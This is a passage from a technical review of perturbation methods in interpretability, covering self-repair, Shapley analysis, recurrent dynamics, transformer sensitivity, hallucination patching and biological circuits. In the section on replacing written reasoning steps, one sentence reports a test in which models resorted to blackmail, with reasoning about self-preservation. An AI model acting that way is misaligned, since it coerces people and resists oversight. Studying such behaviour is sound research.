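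The choice of ablation also changes how much compensation appears. In this example, setting the core to its neutral value of 1 raises r's activity on the first prompt by 1.5, while setting the core to 0 raises that activity by 2. Zero ablation would therefore make self-repair through the same connection appear a third larger.

Real networks are nonlinear, so the law needs testing. Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the answer, and the researchers treated these neurons as the core. They examined 81 downstream units and directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

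They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contributions at +1/2 and −1/2. The predictions explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points predicted the contributions more accurately, so the response is smooth and nearly linear. It levels off past a full swap. Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output weights tended to have stronger coupling, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The alignment does not predict the sign of the coupling, so distinguishing a counterweight from a relay requires an intervention.

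In the GPT-2 circuit, Ahmad and colleagues dosed two of the name movers and measured the ten known heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all of them counterweights, including five backup name movers. The strongest was a negative name mover, with a slope seven times the next largest. An eighth head had a curved response because it read the core mainly through that negative name mover. Its response became nearly straight when they dosed the negative name mover along with the core.

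### Telling a backup from a counterweight

The two accounts differ less than their terms suggest. A head counts as a counterweight if it has a negative slope, meaning that it supports the right name more when the name movers carry less signal, even if it already supports that name in the reference run. Both papers describe this rise, but they differ on whether the heads already respond to the name movers before any damage.

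A linear response does not settle this. In Gong and colleagues' example, ablating b has an effect of (1 − q) × b, which also grows linearly as q falls. The backup has no effect when q is exactly 1, but it already has one when q is 0.99. Ahmad and colleagues would describe it as a standing coupling that happens to cancel at one point.

Small doses are the most informative. If an experimenter weakens the name movers by 1 or 2 percent, a counterweight should respond immediately and in proportion, while a component that activates only after a failure should not respond until the reduction passes some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues accept that it would contradict their account if a component with almost no coupling in the intact model became active under ablation.

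Gong and colleagues collected data close to what this test requires. They weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter and measured how much further performance fell when they also ablated a backup head.

| Name movers weakened by | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in logit difference from ablating a backup | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

The steps are almost equal, with no sign of a threshold, which favours a standing coupling. However, averaging over eight heads could hide different thresholds in individual heads, and the smallest step is still a quarter.

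Head 6 in layer 10 may be an exception. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup because its direct contribution tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 after they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of −0.012 for the same head, too small to distinguish from zero. That is roughly the pattern that would count against their account, but the experiments are not equivalent. Gong and colleagues deleted three name movers and measured a direct effect, while Ahmad and colleagues dosed two and measured a total effect. With a different reference, Ahmad and colleagues also found reliable slopes for all ten heads. Measuring both effects for this head under the same small doses would be a better test than either experiment.

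### Compensation and model size

Counterweights and backups can both operate in one network, and Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured their shares. They used the same sentence task and ablated retrieval heads, which find the right name and raise its score. The drop in the logit difference is then

drop = deficit − release − backup response − normalization

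The deficit is the direct contribution of the ablated heads. Copy-suppression heads, such as the one in GPT-2 with the strongest effect, lower the correct name's score, and release is how much less they lower it after the ablation. The backup response is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and the last term is the effect of rescaling. When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from release and 0.51 from the backup response.

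The study then compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. When damage lowered the logit difference by 0.5, the smallest model restored about 0.55, so the difference ended slightly higher than before. The largest restored only about 0.12. One reason is that the damage could remove more suppression in the smallest model, whose copy-suppression heads normally lowered the logit difference by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the largest.

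In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues held selected heads at their reference outputs to keep them from responding. The table shows how much the logit difference dropped in four of the models. Negative numbers mean it rose.

| Model | Deficit | All heads free | Backups held | Backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
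| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The larger models still have backups. In the 12B model, holding the backups increased the drop by 0.30, even though the net response of all its remaining attention heads was only 0.07. With both backups and suppressors held, the drop exceeded the deficit, so the rest of the network must have made the damage worse. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing responses cancel more in larger models, but they have not tested whether this explains the trend with size.

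This matters for compression, which reduces the memory and computation a model needs by storing weights less precisely or deleting parts. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits, the share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55 percent in the smallest Pythia model to 91 percent in the largest, with some variation in between. A compression method that seems harmless in a small model may therefore do more damage in a large one. The evidence covers one task and only one trained model of each size in a family.

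### Recovery from corrupted inputs

A language model can also give the right answer when its prompt has missing, replaced or misspelled words. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, treat this as a separate problem from repair after ablation, because here the input is damaged and every component is intact. They studied five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and small attention-only transformers trained only on uncorrupted number sequences.

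They patched clean values into the corrupted run, one token position at a time. At the first layer of their ten-layer transformer, patching a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of patching an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and in late layers almost all of the effect was at the final position. Part of this pattern follows from the architecture. Uncorrupted positions start out identical in both runs, so patching them at the input has no effect, and the model produces its answer at the final position. The depth of the crossover is more informative because it shows where the effects of the corruption have moved to other positions, but the patches do not identify a repair mechanism.

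Ablating four, six or all eight heads in a single layer of the small transformer left accuracy close to normal on average. Recovery therefore does not seem to depend on a specialized set of heads in one layer, though the average could hide a layer that matters more.

Garg and Beck also moved the clean state toward the corrupted one in steps and compared the change in the right answer's logit with the change the gradient predicted. The prediction worked well for small steps. Its error was about twice as large for prompts on which the model failed as for prompts on which it recovered, and about four times as large at the full step. They attribute this to greater curvature along the direction of corruption. But larger displacements could produce the same pattern, because errors from higher-order terms grow faster the further a state moves. Training the small model on moderately corrupted sequences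 made its response more nearly linear, and it still got half the answers right at 90 percent corruption, up from 40 percent.

### Dividing the credit over many ablations

Conditional co-ablation measures a component in two states of the network. Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis instead averages its effect over many combinations of missing components. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) gives the value of component i as

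φᵢ = (1/N) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(N−1, |S|)

where N is the number of components, V(S) is the network's performance when only the components in S are working, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The number C(N−1, |S|) counts the sets of the same size, so each size has equal weight. As in the Shapley-Shubik method for inputs, one can instead switch the components on in every possible order and average what each adds.

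Suppose an output of 1 requires component C and either A or B, and is otherwise 0. Removing C alone lowers the output to 0, while removing A or B alone changes nothing, so single removals give C a score of 1 and A and B scores of 0. The components can be switched on in six orders. C completes the output in four of them (ABC, BAC, ACB and BCA), A in one (CAB) and B in one (CBA). Each component's Shapley value here is the fraction of orders in which it completes the output, which is 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B. These values add up to the full output, interchangeable components receive equal values, and a component that never adds anything receives zero.

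GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 2^144 sets, or about 2 × 10^43, which is too many to evaluate, so researchers sample random orders instead. Dividing credit among paths is even harder, because a small network can have thousands of them. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) proposes a measure that takes less computation and equals the Shapley value whenever the output is linear in each path while the others stay fixed. The output in the example above, C × (A + B − AB), has this form, and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero also give 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The measures can disagree when the output does not have this form.

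In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared removing one element at a time with Shapley values in a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections hardly affected the score, yet cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. Neuron 0 was the most important neuron by Shapley value. The Shapley analysis also gave a large negative value to a connection from input −4 to neuron 0, although cutting that connection alone had suggested it was unimportant.

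Fakhar and Hilgetag found out why by following the activity during play. Neuron 0 stands for the action of doing nothing. Input −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Cutting only the self-connection makes the player freeze, but cutting the input as well restores normal play. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, because a second injury reverses the deficit from the first.

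Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single removals give biased results, but whether they do depends on the question. Single removal is the right test of what happens when neuron 0 alone fails, and it correctly predicts almost no change. The Shapley value describes neuron 0's average importance across many damaged networks, most of which would never occur in practice.

### Activity and causal contribution

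A component's activity can be a poor guide to its contribution. Suppose an output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. An input with an activity of 1 has a Shapley value of 1 if the other input is 0, but 1/2 if the other input is also 1.

In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) compared units' activity with their causal contributions in an echo state network, a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and fixed, so that training sets only the output weights. The network had to continue a chaotic series of numbers, and they calculated a Shapley value for every unit at every time step. The contributions added up to the network's output, as Shapley values must, but were often very different from the units' activity. One unit's activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its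 contribution was large. Other units with very similar activity made very different contributions.

Part of the reason is the readout, which can multiply a faint signal by a large weight. Removing a unit also changes the activity of the others, and the Shapley value includes those changes. Fakhar and colleagues therefore warn against inferring a neuron's role from recordings alone when the later processing is unknown. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the Shapley calculation to outputs with many dimensions, measuring each unit's contribution to every part of the output.

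Dividing credit fairly among components does not determine the mechanism. The table compares the network that needs C and either A or B with one that adds its components' contributions.

| | C and either A or B | 2/3 C + 1/6 A + 1/6 B |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of C, A and B | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Loss from removing C, A or B alone | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Loss from removing A and B together | 1 | 1/3 |
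| Interaction between A and B | −1/2 | 0 |

The Shapley values are identical, although A and B are substitutes in the first network and independent in the second. The last row uses a pairwise extension that Fakhar and Hilgetag applied to the game-playing network. It takes the Shapley value of A and B treated as one component, then subtracts the value each has when the other is missing. In the first network the result is 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/2, and the negative sign means the roles of A and B overlap. The extension needs several Shapley analyses for every pair, so Fakhar and Hilgetag reduced their sample from 1,000 random orders to 100, which made the estimates less certain.

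## Perturbations over time in recurrent networks and generated text

A brief change to a recurrent network may fade within a few steps or persist for the rest of the run. Researchers can often predict which will happen by studying the network near its fixed points, the states that its update rule leaves unchanged. When a model generates text, the effect also depends on whether the change is large enough to alter a token, because every later step uses that token as input.

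### Finding fixed points

With the input held at a constant x, a fixed point is a state h* for which F(h*, x) = h*. Trained networks have too many units for anyone to solve this equation by hand, so in 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak proposed a numerical search. It uses the squared speed of a state,

q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖²

which measures how far the network would move in one step.

1. Run the network on its task and record the states it visits.
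2. Start from one of these states and use gradient descent to lower q, changing the state but not the weights or the input.
3. Keep the end point if q is close to zero, and repeat from other starting states.
4. Compute the Jacobian and its eigenvalues at every point found.

In the earlier one-unit network, h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + 1, so q = ½(1 − 0.5h)², which is zero at the fixed point h = 2. Because the search follows the slope of q instead of the network's own dynamics, it also finds unstable fixed points, which an ordinary run would leave after a tiny perturbation. These points can be important because they often lie on the boundary between two outcomes.

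The search may also stop at a slow point, where q is small but not zero. The gradient of q, (J − I)ᵀ(F(h, x) − h), is zero there even though the state is still moving, so J must have an eigenvalue of exactly 1. The network drifts past a slow point, but it may stay nearby long enough to hold a memory for the length of a task.

### A line attractor

Near a fixed point, the Jacobian is roughly the same at every step, so its eigenvalues predict how a small perturbation changes over time. After n steps, the component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by λⁿ, so it shrinks if |λ| < 1 and grows if |λ| > 1.

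An eigenvalue of 1 preserves a kick. In a line attractor, fixed points form a continuous line, and the eigenvalue along the line is 1. Take two units that do not interact, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. A kick of (1, 1) then develops as follows:

(1, 1) → (1, 0.5) → (1, 0.25) → (1, 0.125)

After three steps, the network's state retains the first part of the kick but has lost most of the second. A network can add up evidence this way because each new piece pushes the state along the line, where it stays. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found line attractors in networks trained to identify the direction of motion and the sentiment of a text.

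Trained networks approximate the ideal eigenvalue. A perturbation halves in about 69 steps when the eigenvalue is 0.99, and in about 7 when it is 0.9.

If the units interact, the direction of a kick can be a poor guide to what the network will retain. Suppose the Jacobian has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5). The eigenvalues are still 1 and 0.5, but the network now retains the sum of the kick's two components, which ends up in the first unit. A kick of (0, 1) becomes (0.5, 0.5), then (0.75, 0.25), and approaches (1, 0). A kick of (1, −1) halves at every step and dies out, although it initially changes the first unit by 1.

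Like other linear predictions, these hold only for small perturbations. They also require a constant input, because a changing input moves the fixed points.

### Testing an account of a trained network

A description of a network's dynamics should also predict what happens when someone alters the network's connections. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (2025) reduces a trained recurrent network to a circuit of a few nodes. The network was trained to judge either motion or colour, depending on the context. In the small circuit, the motion-context node inhibits the colour nodes. Weakening those connections made the circuit respond to colour on motion trials, where colour is irrelevant.

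That weakening corresponds to a specific pattern of small changes across the full network's weights, so researchers can make the equivalent intervention there even if no single neuron represents colour. The full network's connectivity, translated into the small circuit's terms, correlated with the circuit's own connectivity at 0.89.

Torre and colleagues studied a case in which fixed points explain very little. They trained recurrent networks to imitate hidden Markov models, which switch at random between hidden states and emit outputs with different probabilities in each state. Without input, the trained networks always settled at a single fixed point, rather than having a stable fixed point for each hidden state.

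These networks normally receive random noise at every step. Under noise, their states moved around closed orbits, slowly through regions that corresponded to different outputs and quickly between them. Torre and colleagues therefore mapped the states by how long the network took to switch outputs from each starting point. Switching took more than eight steps on average from the slow regions and fewer than two from the fast crossings. In the zones between the slow regions and the fast crossings, noise could start a crossing.

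Next they started 30 runs from the same state and varied how much noise the runs shared. Runs that began in a slow region spread apart as their noise differed, and only some switched, while runs that began in a crossing all continued to the next slow region regardless of the noise.

In a network imitating a two-state model, two groups of three neurons became active as the network began to cross from one slow region to another. Torre and colleagues changed the activity of these "kick neurons" and compared each perturbed run with a reference run that had the same starting state and noise. Silencing the neurons trapped the network in its current slow region, and doubling their activity sent it past the next one. Removing or doubling the noise that reached them through two larger populations had similar effects. The same changes to neurons outside those populations did not disrupt the switching.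 General damage would not easily explain these results, because opposite manipulations had opposite effects and manipulating the control neurons produced neither effect.

### Transplanting a memory

A recurrent policy is a network that controls an agent and stores its memory in a hidden state. A change to that state can persist through the recurrent connections, or by changing an action and therefore what the agent observes next.

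In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on mazes and arcade games. In the maze task, the agent sees only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it. Whenever it reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its hidden state. After some exploration, it repeats one route, and its hidden state traces a closed loop.

Li and colleagues added random vectors to the hidden state to test whether the loop was a limit cycle, a loop that nearby states approach. In the mazes and most of the games, the state soon returned to the loop. Returning took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, where moving enemies or fish keep the observations from repeating.

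If every step shrinks the difference between two hidden states to at most 0.9 of its size, a loop of 20 steps shrinks it to at most about 12 percent. This explains why a perturbed hidden state returns to its loop when the observations repeat exactly, but the agent's actions must also produce those observations. Li and colleagues replayed one sequence of observations starting from 100,000 random hidden states. Many settled into loops that would have produced the wrong actions, so those loops could not have continued in the real maze.

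They then transplanted a hidden state from a settled run into an agent at the start of an episode. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in the hidden state that correlate most strongly with features of the route, to find out which part of the state mattered. The table gives the peak of the distribution of the agent's settling times.

| Starting hidden state | Steps to settle |
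|---|---|
| Empty memory | About 250 |
| Whole state from a settled run | About 50 |
| Route-related directions kept, the rest randomized | About 50 |
| Route-related directions randomized, the rest kept | About 250 |

The two randomized controls link the benefit of the transplanted state to its route-related directions. Scrambling all the other directions preserved the benefit, and scrambling only the route-related ones removed it. Li and colleagues call the other directions causally irrelevant for the task, but the experiment measured only the speed of settling, in one maze setting with one kind of network. Transplanting a state from a different maze would be a useful further control because it could separate memory of a particular route from a general tendency to stop exploring.

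### Inactivation and relearning

Neuroscientists often silence part of a circuit and use the size of the behavioural change to measure that part's involvement. *Recurrent neural circuits overcome partial inactivation by compensation and re-learning* (2024) tests this reasoning on recurrent networks trained to make perceptual decisions. The damage to behaviour depended on how silencing changed the network's dynamics, and could be small when other pathways compensated. The study's preprint reports that silencing had weaker effects in networks that distributed the computation more widely, and that its effects were easier to detect in reaction times than in choices.

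A leaky line attractor shows why the timing of a decision can be more sensitive to a perturbation than the choice itself. Suppose a network adds 1 unit of evidence per step and decides when the total reaches 5. With an eigenvalue of 1, it decides at step 5. If silencing some neurons lowers the eigenvalue to 0.9, the totals become 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44, 4.10, 4.69 and 5.22. The network then makes the same choice at step 7, so an experimenter who recorded only choices would see no effect.

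Networks that kept learning during the inactivation recovered their function, often much faster than they had first learned the task. Researchers who tested a network after it recovered could therefore mistakenly conclude that the silenced neurons were never involved. To detect changes that may not show in behaviour, the study introduces a Functional Integrity Index, which measures how far a perturbation has altered the network's computation. Animals may show a similar recovery. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) found that a choice bias in monkeys faded within 30 minutes even though the silencing continued.

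Inactivation can also reveal errors in a model that seems correct. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2026) reconstructed two simulated reference circuits with several types of recurrent network and then silenced one area. Silencing it lowered the rate of successful trials by 3 percentage points in one reference circuit and, by design, had no effect in the other. In one type of reconstruction, it made every trial successful. Models with more biological constraints came much closer to the effects in the reference circuits.

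### The token threshold

Text generation also feeds a network's output back into its input, but the model first has to choose a single token. Suppose it always picks the token with the highest logit, and the top two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.9. A perturbation that narrows the gap by 0.09 leaves the text unchanged. One that reverses the order of the two logits changes the token, and from then on the perturbed and unperturbed runs receive different input. The size of this new difference depends on the two tokens and very little on the size of the original perturbation.

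Random sampling has a threshold too. If a token has a probability of 0.60, the software can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and choose that token whenever the number is below 0.60. To compare runs with and without a perturbation, both must use the same random numbers. A perturbation that lowers the probability to 0.59 then changes the choice only if the number falls between 0.59 and 0.60, which happens 1 percent of the time. If every token had the same independent 1 percent chance of changing, about half of all pairs of runs would still have identical text after 69 tokens.

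As long as the perturbed and unperturbed runs generate the same text, the perturbation survives only in the cached keys and values. It may fade there, or it may persist until two candidate tokens are so close in probability that it changes which one is selected.

### What expands and contracts inside a transformer

Jaca and colleagues measured how a perturbation spreads through the layers and how the generated texts then separate. Their main model was a 28-layer version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, and they repeated the layer measurements on Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. They computed Jacobians for the separate parts of a layer.

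| Part | Effect on a small perturbation |
|---|---|
| MLP | Can expand it at every layer, and expands a random one on average in all but the first few |
| Attention | Can expand it at every layer, and spreads it to later positions |
| Normalization | Removes the part that points along the state and divides the rest by the state's typical size |
| Residual connection | Carries it forward unchanged, alongside whatever the layer adds |

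"Can expand" means that the largest singular value is above 1, so perturbations grow in at least one direction, though a typical perturbation may still shrink. For the MLPs, Jaca and colleagues also measured the average over all directions and derived a formula that predicts this average from the size of the weights and the activity of the units. The formula tracked the measured values closely in most layers.

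A perturbation affects attention in two ways. If A is the matrix of attention weights, X the states and W the matrices that determine what a head copies, the head's output changes by

δY = (δA) X W + A (δX) W

The first term is the effect of the change in attention weights, and it makes attention nonlinear. It would be zero if every position put all its attention on one other position, but the measured attention was never that concentrated. The second term mixes the perturbed states using the original attention weights.

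The largest expansion through attention grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Jaca and colleagues connect this to the nonlinear coupling, but simple copying would give the same growth. If N positions each copy one perturbation of length 1, the copies have a combined length of √N.

Normalization contracts a perturbation only if the state is large enough. It shrinks the remaining part of the perturbation to a quarter when the state's typical entry is 4, but doubles it when the typical entry is 0.5. The residual connection's role is also more mixed than the paper suggests when it summarizes the connection as promoting stability. By the paper's own derivation, the connection preserves perturbations, including the part that normalization removes from the input to the next MLP or attention step.

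To see the combined result, Jaca and colleagues made small random changes around one token and followed them through complete layers. The response grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last ones. They suggest that the final contraction reflects the model's prediction of the next token becoming fixed, but they did not test this by intervening. In the middle layers, the response was nearly proportional to the initial change, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 (exact proportionality would give 1). The proportionality broke down for the smallest changes, where rounding errors in the 16-bit arithmetic set a minimum size for the response.

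### From a hidden difference to a different text

For the second stage, Jaca and colleagues perturbed the vectors of a prompt, such as a question about engines for interstellar travel, and let the model write its answer. The perturbations had a total length of about 0.0004, which was large enough not to be lost to rounding error but small enough not to change the first token.

In about 90 percent of pairs, both runs at first picked the same tokens while their final-layer states differed, and the distance between those states sometimes shrank. Once the runs picked different tokens, the distance jumped and kept growing until it levelled off. The other 10 percent followed different patterns. Jaca and colleagues found the same two stages, with a smoother transition, when they compared whole sentences using a separate text-embedding model.

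They also limited how far back attention could reach and recorded how many tokens passed before the texts differed.

| Attention window | Result |
|---|---|
| One token | The texts never differ |
| Very small | The texts differ almost at once |
| Intermediate | The texts never differ |
| Large | The texts always differ, after a delay |

The first result follows from the architecture, since a position that takes input only from itself cannot receive a perturbation from other positions. The intermediate windows are more informative. Jaca and colleagues explain that tokens identical in both runs gradually fill the window until it no longer contains the perturbed prompt.

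If the limit applies in each layer separately, the perturbation can persist after the prompt has left the window, because each layer can carry it further. With a window of 16 tokens and 28 layers, it can travel up to 28 × 15 = 420 positions. If the texts still match after that, the perturbation is gone and the two runs stay identical from then on.

Results from the very small windows are harder to interpret. A model trained to use its whole context may produce poor text when it can attend to only a few tokens, and a perturbation may then change its output unusually easily. The experiment shows that a perturbation must remain accessible through attention to affect later text, but it does not measure how sensitive the intact model is.

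### Whether the word chaos fits

A chaotic system is deterministic, its state stays within bounds and never settles into repetition, and its largest Lyapunov exponent is positive, which means that nearby starting points separate exponentially on average. Jaca and colleagues argue that language models show signs of chaos. They are right about the sensitivity, because a tiny change to the prompt's vectors can lead to a different answer.

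However, the separation is not exponential. The measured exponent was often negative before the first different token, and afterward the distance grew in jumps. Exponential curves fitted the data poorly. Jaca and colleagues conclude that the exponent cannot be estimated reliably because text consists of separate tokens, so they instead count the tokens before the texts first differ.

A threshold can produce such a jump in a system that is not chaotic at all. Take the rule

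x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 0.5 if x(t) is at least 0.5, and 0.5 x(t) otherwise

Starting points of 0.4999 and 0.5001 move to about 0.25 and 0.75 after one step, then approach 0 and 1. The rule halves any small difference between two states unless they are on opposite sides of the threshold, and each run approaches a stable fixed point. The sudden separation of two nearly equal states is therefore weak evidence of chaos.

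The negative exponents do not rule out chaos either, because Jaca and colleagues measured distances only between the states of the newest tokens. The full state of a text generator also includes the cached keys and values for the whole context, so a difference could grow in the cache while it shrinks at the newest position.

Another objection is that a computer has finitely many states, so a deterministic generator that runs forever must eventually repeat itself. This matters little in practice, because a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a window of 3,096 tokens allow about 10^16,000 possible contexts. Physicists also call weather simulations chaotic, although these run on finite computers. A more serious limitation is that answers end, often too early to distinguish a very long transient from permanent irregularity.

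As further evidence, Jaca and colleagues report that plots of when a run returns near an earlier state resemble those of known chaotic systems, and that final-layer states seem to lie on a structure with far fewer dimensions than the model's 1,536. But the estimated dimension depends on how one measures distance, and the study of whole texts covers only one small model. "Sensitive dependence with a token threshold" describes the findings better than chaos in the strict sense.

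### Correct and hallucinated continuations

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, tested whether a patch could bring two runs back together after one token made them diverge. The study looked at hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 61 prompts 20 times each with random sampling. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with "Naypyidaw" and sometimes with "Yangon", a former capital.

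Akarlar copied a state from one completion into another completion of the same prompt, at the newest token and in one layer at a time. Each layer had 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts. Copying a hallucinated state into a correct run produced a hallucination in an average of 68.5 percent of trials across all layers, with a peak of 87.5 percent at layer 20. Copying a correct state into a hallucinated run produced a correct answer in an average of 16.0 percent, with a peak of 33.3 percent at layer 24.

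The controls for the correcting direction were as follows.

| Intervention on a hallucinated run | Correct answers | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| State from a correct run of the same prompt | 33.3% | 24 |
| State from a correct run of a different prompt | 12.5% | 48 |
| State from another hallucinated run | 12.5% | 24 |
| No patch, prompt sampled again | 10.4% | 48 |

Akarlar interprets hallucination as an attractor that is easy to enter and hard to leave. The evidence for this asymmetry is weak, because the corrupting direction has no such controls. When Akarlar sampled the prompts again without any patch, about 90 percent of the answers were not correct, so a high rate of hallucination might occur largely without the patch. The hallucination rate was also at least 54 percent whichever layer was patched, as one might expect if the choice of layer mattered little. A fair control would continue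 the correct runs from the same token, either unpatched or patched with a state from another correct run.

The correction rate is also unstable. For a single patch at layer 20 on the first generated token, the paper reports rates of 12.5, 20.8, 29.2 and 33.3 percent in different experiments. The difference from unpatched runs was statistically significant (p = 0.025) in a comparison that used the highest of these rates. Patching four tokens in a row raised the rate from 12.5 to 33.3 percent, and Akarlar takes this as a sign that escape requires sustained intervention. However, the rates for a single patch span the same range.

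A patch also doesn't change the text already generated. If the model has produced the first token of "Yangon", later steps will still take that token as input, however the experimenter changes one hidden state. This limitation applies in both directions, so it cannot explain the asymmetry, but it means that correction tests whether one patched state can outweigh the text.

Akarlar also found that the model's state at the end of the prompt, before generation began, predicted how often the model would hallucinate, with a correlation of 0.776 across prompts. Most of this correlation came from differences between categories of prompt, such as arithmetic and questions about invented people. Within the three largest categories, the correlation was not statistically significant.

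### Reasoning without written steps

Some models reason in latent steps, passing vectors forward instead of writing tokens. This removes the token threshold and lets researchers patch the intermediate results directly. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer transformer to use six latent steps on a problem with known intermediate values:

s₂ = x₁ × x₂ + 1

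s₃ = s₂ × x₃ + 1

All arithmetic is modulo 50, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, s₂ is 13, and the answer s₃ is 66 − 50 = 16.

Liang and Pan changed one input and then restored states from the original run at different positions. When they changed x₂, restoring the state at the marker that opens the latent steps recovered every original answer at the best layer. At some layers, restoring the first latent step recovered about 80 percent of the original answers and restoring the second recovered about 70 percent, but restoring later steps recovered none. When they changed x₃, restoring latent steps never recovered the original answer, but restoring the answer position did. The model therefore computes s₂ early in the latent steps and combines it with x₃ at the end.

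The failure at later steps does not show that the model ignores them. Liang and Pan could read s₂ from all six steps. When they blocked the answer position from attending to the opening marker and to all but one latent step, leaving any one of the first four steps visible preserved most of the accuracy. As with the redundant components discussed earlier, restoring the third step alone may fail because the answer position also reads the first two, which are still corrupted. Restoring the opening marker works better because the later steps can then recompute their values from it.

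The model didn't extend this procedure to longer problems. With four or more multiplications, usually only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. With prime moduli, accuracy fell and the signs of step-by-step computation largely disappeared. Multiplying by 10 modulo a prime such as 53 keeps all 53 values distinct, whereas multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so the model can discard much of what came before.

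### Replacing a written step

When a model writes its reasoning as text, an experimenter can replace a sentence and let the model continue. A single continuation is weak evidence of the sentence's effect, because random sampling alone can change the answer. In 2025, Paul Bogdan, Uzay Macar and colleagues therefore generated 100 continuations from each point in the reasoning. They compared the final answers when the model wrote a given sentence with the answers when it wrote a sentence with a different meaning.

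Suppose the answer is right in 80 of 100 continuations with the original sentence and in 50 of 100 with the alternatives. The estimated effect is then 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Sentences that set out a plan or backtracked from an earlier step tended to have the largest effects.

The model may also compensate by writing the missing idea again a few sentences later. In a second study that year, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer returned. Important planning statements were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects.

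They also found that changing a step to a sentence written by the experimenters had small, unstable effects on the model's decisions, while changing it to one selected from the model's own alternatives had larger effects. The experimenters' sentence may be one the model would never write, which raises the same concern as patching in an unnatural hidden state. In a test where models resorted to blackmail, resampling the sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the decision, even though those sentences appeared to give the reason for it.

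## Perturbation experiments in biological neural circuits

Researchers can restart a language model from the same sentence a hundred times, but they can't return a living brain to an earlier state. Without an exact reference run, they have to estimate the response from averages:

response ≈ average activity after stimulation − average activity without it

If activity varies between trials with a standard deviation of 2, then 32 trials of each kind give this difference a standard error of 0.5, so a response of 1 is barely detectable. Averaging can also hide a response whose sign depends on the brain's state, just as the Jacobian lens hides effects that reverse between contexts.

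The intervention is also less precise. Current from an electrode may spread to neighbouring cells, and stimulation usually adds to a neuron's other inputs instead of fixing its activity at a chosen value. Experimenters also record only some of the cells, so an unrecorded cell may cause a correlation between two recorded ones. Stimulating one of the two recorded cells at random times removes this ambiguity, because the timing does not depend on the unrecorded cell, but the response may still travel through other unrecorded cells.

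In optogenetics, researchers genetically modify neurons to produce light-sensitive proteins, so that light can activate or silence the neurons. They often combine this with calcium imaging, in which another protein glows more brightly when a neuron is active.

### The signal propagation atlas of *C. elegans*

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 188 neurons in its head, and anatomists have mapped the physical connections between them. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how activity spreads among these neurons.

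1. They immobilized an awake worm and activated one neuron with a focused laser for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.
2. They recorded calcium activity across the whole head for 30 seconds, then activated another neuron, choosing the order mostly at random. A session lasted up to 40 minutes.
3. They identified each neuron by its colour, position and size, which let them combine recordings from 113 worms.
4. For each pair of neurons, they tested whether the responses were larger and more consistent than chance fluctuations, correcting for the large number of pairs.

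The imaging light can activate neurons. *TWISP*, which describes the modified worm, reports that the blue light typically used for calcium imaging activates a common light-sensitive protein to about 35 percent of its peak current. The atlas therefore used a protein that responds to purple light.

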